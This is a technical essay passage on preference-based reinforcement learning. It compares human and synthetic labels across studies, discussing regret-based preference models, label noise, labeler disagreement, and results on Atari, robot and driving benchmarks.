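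*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a gamble to demonstrate a drawback of error-free labels. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 points or a gamble that wins 11 points half the time and loses 10 otherwise. The gamble is the better choice because it gains half a point on average. If a win were worth only 9 points, the gamble would lose half a point on average. But an error-free labeler who compares single outcomes ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss last in both cases, so no number of these labels can show whether the agent should gamble.

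A labeler who makes more mistakes when two outcomes are close in value provides more information than one who never makes mistakes, because the frequency of mistakes indicates how far apart the outcomes are. The lack of this information in error-free labels probably mattered less in the 2017 experiments, since each clip combined the rewards of many steps.

### How a person can sensibly prefer the lower total

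Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 20 for reaching a goal. Two clips start four steps from the goal and last three steps. In clip A, the agent walks away from the goal and picks up a coin worth 2 points on its last step. In clip B, it walks toward the goal.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Points earned in the clip | −1 | −3 |
| Steps left to the goal | 7 | 1 |
| Most points the agent can still earn | 13 | 19 |
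| Sum of both | 12 | 16 |

The program labels clip A the winner because −1 is more than −3. Most people would probably choose clip B, in which the agent is about to score. At the start of either clip, the best possible play would have earned 16 points. The agent in clip B can still get all 16, while the one in clip A has lost 4 of them through poor play.

Knox and colleagues call this loss regret. When actions have predictable results, it is

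regret = most points available at the start − (points earned in the clip + most points available at the end)

They propose that people judge clips by regret instead of by the reward collected. Their formula for the probability that a person prefers clip 1 is the Bradley-Terry formula with negative regret in place of the sums:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(−regret₁) / (exp(−regret₁) + exp(−regret₂))

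In the example, this gives clip B a 98% chance of winning. The original formula gives it 12%.

The 2017 instruction to judge only what a clip shows moves contractors' choices closer to the program's rule. A contractor who followed it strictly would choose clip A, but the Enduro contractors gave credit for progress anyway.

### Do people judge the reward or the decisions?

To find out which formula describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to judge clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination added 50 points and hitting a sheep subtracted 50. Road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the score by a point or two per step.

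The researchers first explained these rewards as amounts of money and had participants drive the van themselves. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers discarded data from people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people. Because these participants had learned the scoring rules, ignorance of the rules is unlikely to explain answers that departed from the sum of rewards.

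The regret formula predicted people's answers better than the sum of rewards did. Its average cross-entropy loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the sum of rewards and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving people's actual answers a typical probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, so both formulas were weak predictors and left much of what people chose unexplained.

A more direct test held the difference in reward between the two clips constant. People still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, with a correlation of at least 0.3. So they were considering where a clip started and ended, as well as the points earned in between.

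### What this means for synthetic budgets

Knox and colleagues also trained reward models on different amounts of their human data. With about 180 or more labels, both formulas always led to near-optimal driving. With about 90 or fewer, the regret formula succeeded more often. On this simple task, using the wrong formula for people's answers raised the number of labels needed but didn't prevent success.

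That result somewhat overstates how well the sum formula worked. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help it, and without that batch the formula led to worse driving than random actions did.

The sum formula also doesn't determine the zero point of the rewards, and shifting that point can change what the agent should do. For example, if a van gains 1 point per step until it reaches its destination, instead of losing 1, it should never arrive. More labels can't correct this, whether from people or a program. The 2017 experiments largely avoided the problem by removing the signal that an episode had ended.

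Judging decisions can also make labels more informative. In simulations on 100 random delivery maps, Knox and colleagues paired each labeling rule with a reward model that assumed the same rule. For every number of labels tested, labels based on regret led to near-optimal driving more often than labels based on reward.

The 2017 reward model was trained on the assumption that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. If people labeled clips by regret, the model would learn how far each action falls short of the best available one, a quantity called the optimal advantage, instead of the reward. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), describes this error. The error isn't necessarily harmful, because using the optimal advantage as a reward gives an agent immediate feedback on whether an action was good. This may partly explain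 why human labels worked on Enduro.

The exchange rate between human and synthetic labels, which the 2017 Atari results suggested was 60%, therefore probably varies by task. It depends on how often the clip with the higher total reward differs from the clip with the better decisions.

### Which departures from the score would more labels cure?

People also depart from the score for reasons that have nothing to do with regret.

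| Departure | Example | Would more labels cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 5 to 10% of the 2018 Atari labels | Mostly |
| Instructions that put something else first | Ant contractors ranked standing above speed | No |
| Encouraging progress | Enduro contractors rewarded approaching other cars | No, but it often helps |
| Disagreement between labelers | One values survival, another shooting | Only in part |
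| Uneven timing | A Hopper contractor left the schedule | Only if they fill the gaps |

Extra human labels don't correct errors that most people make, such as mistaking a hovering robot hand for one grasping an object. If three people each have an independent 10% chance of choosing the wrong clip, their majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if something about the clips gives each person a 60% chance of choosing wrongly, the majority is wrong 65% of the time.

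Mistakes also depend on which pairs people see. For *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) labeled clips of a walking robot themselves, following instructions that mirrored the parts of the true reward. When the program chose pairs on which its reward models disagreed, they could pick a winner in 53% of pairs, and 67% of those answers matched the true reward. When it chose pairs predicted to be easy to tell apart, the figures were 63% and 87%. Per 100 pairs viewed, that makes about 36 correct labels with the first method and 55 with the second, a difference that a test with error-free synthetic labels would not show.

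Choosing pairs on which reward models disagree may still be worthwhile. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) compared this with choosing pairs at random, using only 100 labels from crowd workers. Choosing by disagreement raised the score from 43 to 63 on a hopping task and from 47 to 64 on a maze, averaged over three runs.

Yuan and colleagues told crowd workers to prefer a two-legged robot that walks normally over one that walks abnormally, even if the abnormal one travels further. Even a worker who follows this rule perfectly will sometimes disagree with a score based on forward movement. More labels would teach the agent to walk normally more precisely, but they would not remove this disagreement.

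When people reward progress, the agent can learn unproductive loops, as it did in Montezuma's Revenge. More labels then help only if they include clips of the loop and people rate those clips lower.

When labelers disagree, collecting more labels from the same mix of people moves the reward model toward an average of their views, which may not match what any of them wants. Clearer instructions and screening work better. On a simulated driving task, Yuan and colleagues gave workers five labeled examples with explanations and discarded the work of people who did badly on pairs that experts had labeled. Each measure improved accuracy, and agreement with the experts reached 98%. These measures make labels more consistent, but they also tie them more closely to the researchers' judgment.

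Extra labels help only if they cover stages of training that earlier labels missed. Spreading the existing labels over training could help more than adding more.

### Crowd workers against a program

Yuan and colleagues made the broadest later comparison. They paid about 100 people aged 18 to 45, none with experience in reinforcement learning or robotics. For Atari, workers played each game for at least ten minutes and the researchers collected 2,000 labeled pairs per game. The agents learned from recordings of another agent's play, with three runs per result:

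| Game | True reward | Synthetic labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| Breakout | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Enduro | 196.9 | 189.5 | 191.5 |
| Pong | 14.5 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| Qbert | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |

Agents trained on crowd labels scored higher on all five games than agents trained on synthetic labels, but only the Breakout gap is clearly larger than the variation between runs. On Qbert the synthetic runs had a standard deviation of about 2,400, so a lead of 3,100 over three runs is weak evidence at best. Yuan and colleagues think people notice details of play that the score leaves out.

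These results differ sharply from those of 2017, when human labels failed on Qbert, and 2018, when they did worse than synthetic labels on Breakout. The game alone therefore does not determine whether human labels work better than synthetic ones.

Synthetic labels were almost as good as the true reward on Enduro, a far better result than in 2017, when the agent almost never passed a car. The recordings came from an agent that had already trained for 9 million steps, so they probably contained plenty of passing, which therefore no longer had to be discovered.

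On simulated robots, the gap between crowd labels and computed labels depended on the learning algorithm and the reward model. Yuan and colleagues used nine sets of recordings of Walker, Hopper and Cheetah, with scores scaled so that random behavior gets 0 and an expert gets 100. With the algorithm IQL and a simple reward model similar to the 2017 one, computed labels averaged 73.7 and crowd labels 73.3. With another algorithm, TD3BC, crowd labels scored 23 points lower than computed labels, but 8 points higher when the researchers replaced the simple reward model with one that takes the robot's recent history into account.

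The driving tasks allow a fairer comparison because success meant reaching the destination, not earning the reward used to compute the synthetic labels. Averaged over three scenarios, agents succeeded 71% of the time with crowd labels, 63% with synthetic labels and 70% with a hand-written reward. Most of the crowd's advantage came from a left turn at an intersection, where the rates were 70%, 52% and 53%, respectively. Human labels can produce better results than synthetic ones when the reward used to compute the synthetic labels is imperfect.

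### Ten labels and thousands of copies

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared human and scripted (synthetic) labels on seven sets of recordings. The average was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones, over five runs each. These averages mix scaled scores for the walking and hopping robots with success rates for a robot arm.

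Each agent started from ten labels, and a program then labeled thousands of other pairs by matching their clips to those in the labeled pairs. Four people without a robotics background labeled the arm tasks, and the labels for the other robots came from *Preference Transformer*. The comparison therefore tests whether ten human labels are a good enough starting point for automatic labeling, not whether 700 human labels can replace 700 synthetic ones.

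One Walker dataset accounts for most of the gap, with the score falling from 108.1 with computed labels to 90.8 with human labels. Without it, the averages would be 73.7 and 72.9. This dataset is a poor test of labels, because an agent trained on it with every reward set to zero scored 100.7. The recordings are good enough that an agent does well by staying close to them. The human labels appear to have made the agent worse than it would have been with no reward information, although with only ten labels, a few unlucky answers could be enough to cause this.

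The seven datasets also leave out a Hopper dataset on which scripted labels had failed, even in large numbers. Luu and colleagues used human labels for that dataset in their main results, and the agent scored 91.1, compared with 87.5 with the true reward. Including it would have favored the human labels, so the three-point gap between the averages is weak evidence that scripted labels are better.

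### Fixed recordings and familiar labelers

Learning from recordings removes two of the difficulties that people faced in 2017. The agent's behavior doesn't change while people answer, so labels can't arrive at the wrong moment. Labels also don't affect which clips appear next, so an early misjudgment can't steer the agent away from useful experience. Human labels may therefore look better in these tests than they would during live training. An agent trained on recordings can also score well despite bad labels, as the zero-reward score on Walker shows. For that reason, Mu and colleagues avoided D4RL, the public collection that includes these Walker recordings.

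Live tests with people are rarer and smaller. In *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), five volunteers answered 400 comparisons while a simulated arm learned to open a window. PEBBLE performed poorly, while a version that started from a rough hand-written reward learned faster. The researchers report no matching run with synthetic labels, so the volunteers' answers may not have caused PEBBLE's poor performance. In a separate button-pressing test, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60% even with error-free labels when a program supplied them 5 at a time instead of 50. The volunteers also saw each clip's total reward as a reference, which probably made their answers more like the program's.

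Yuan and colleagues taught a Walker to do repeated front flips with 200 human answers given during live training. This suggests that a few hundred answers can be enough to teach a new trick, but they did not do a run with computed labels for comparison.

In other studies, the labelers knew too much about the task to represent contractors. Mu and colleagues, who labeled their own clips, trained a walking robot with 100 human labels per run, and it scored 421. In their main experiments, the same method scored 796 with a budget of 200 scripted labels. Both the number of labels and the labeler changed, so the scores don't show how much of the gap came from human judgment. The labelers knew the task and followed the structure of its reward, so a contractor with a one-line description would probably have agreed with that reward less often.
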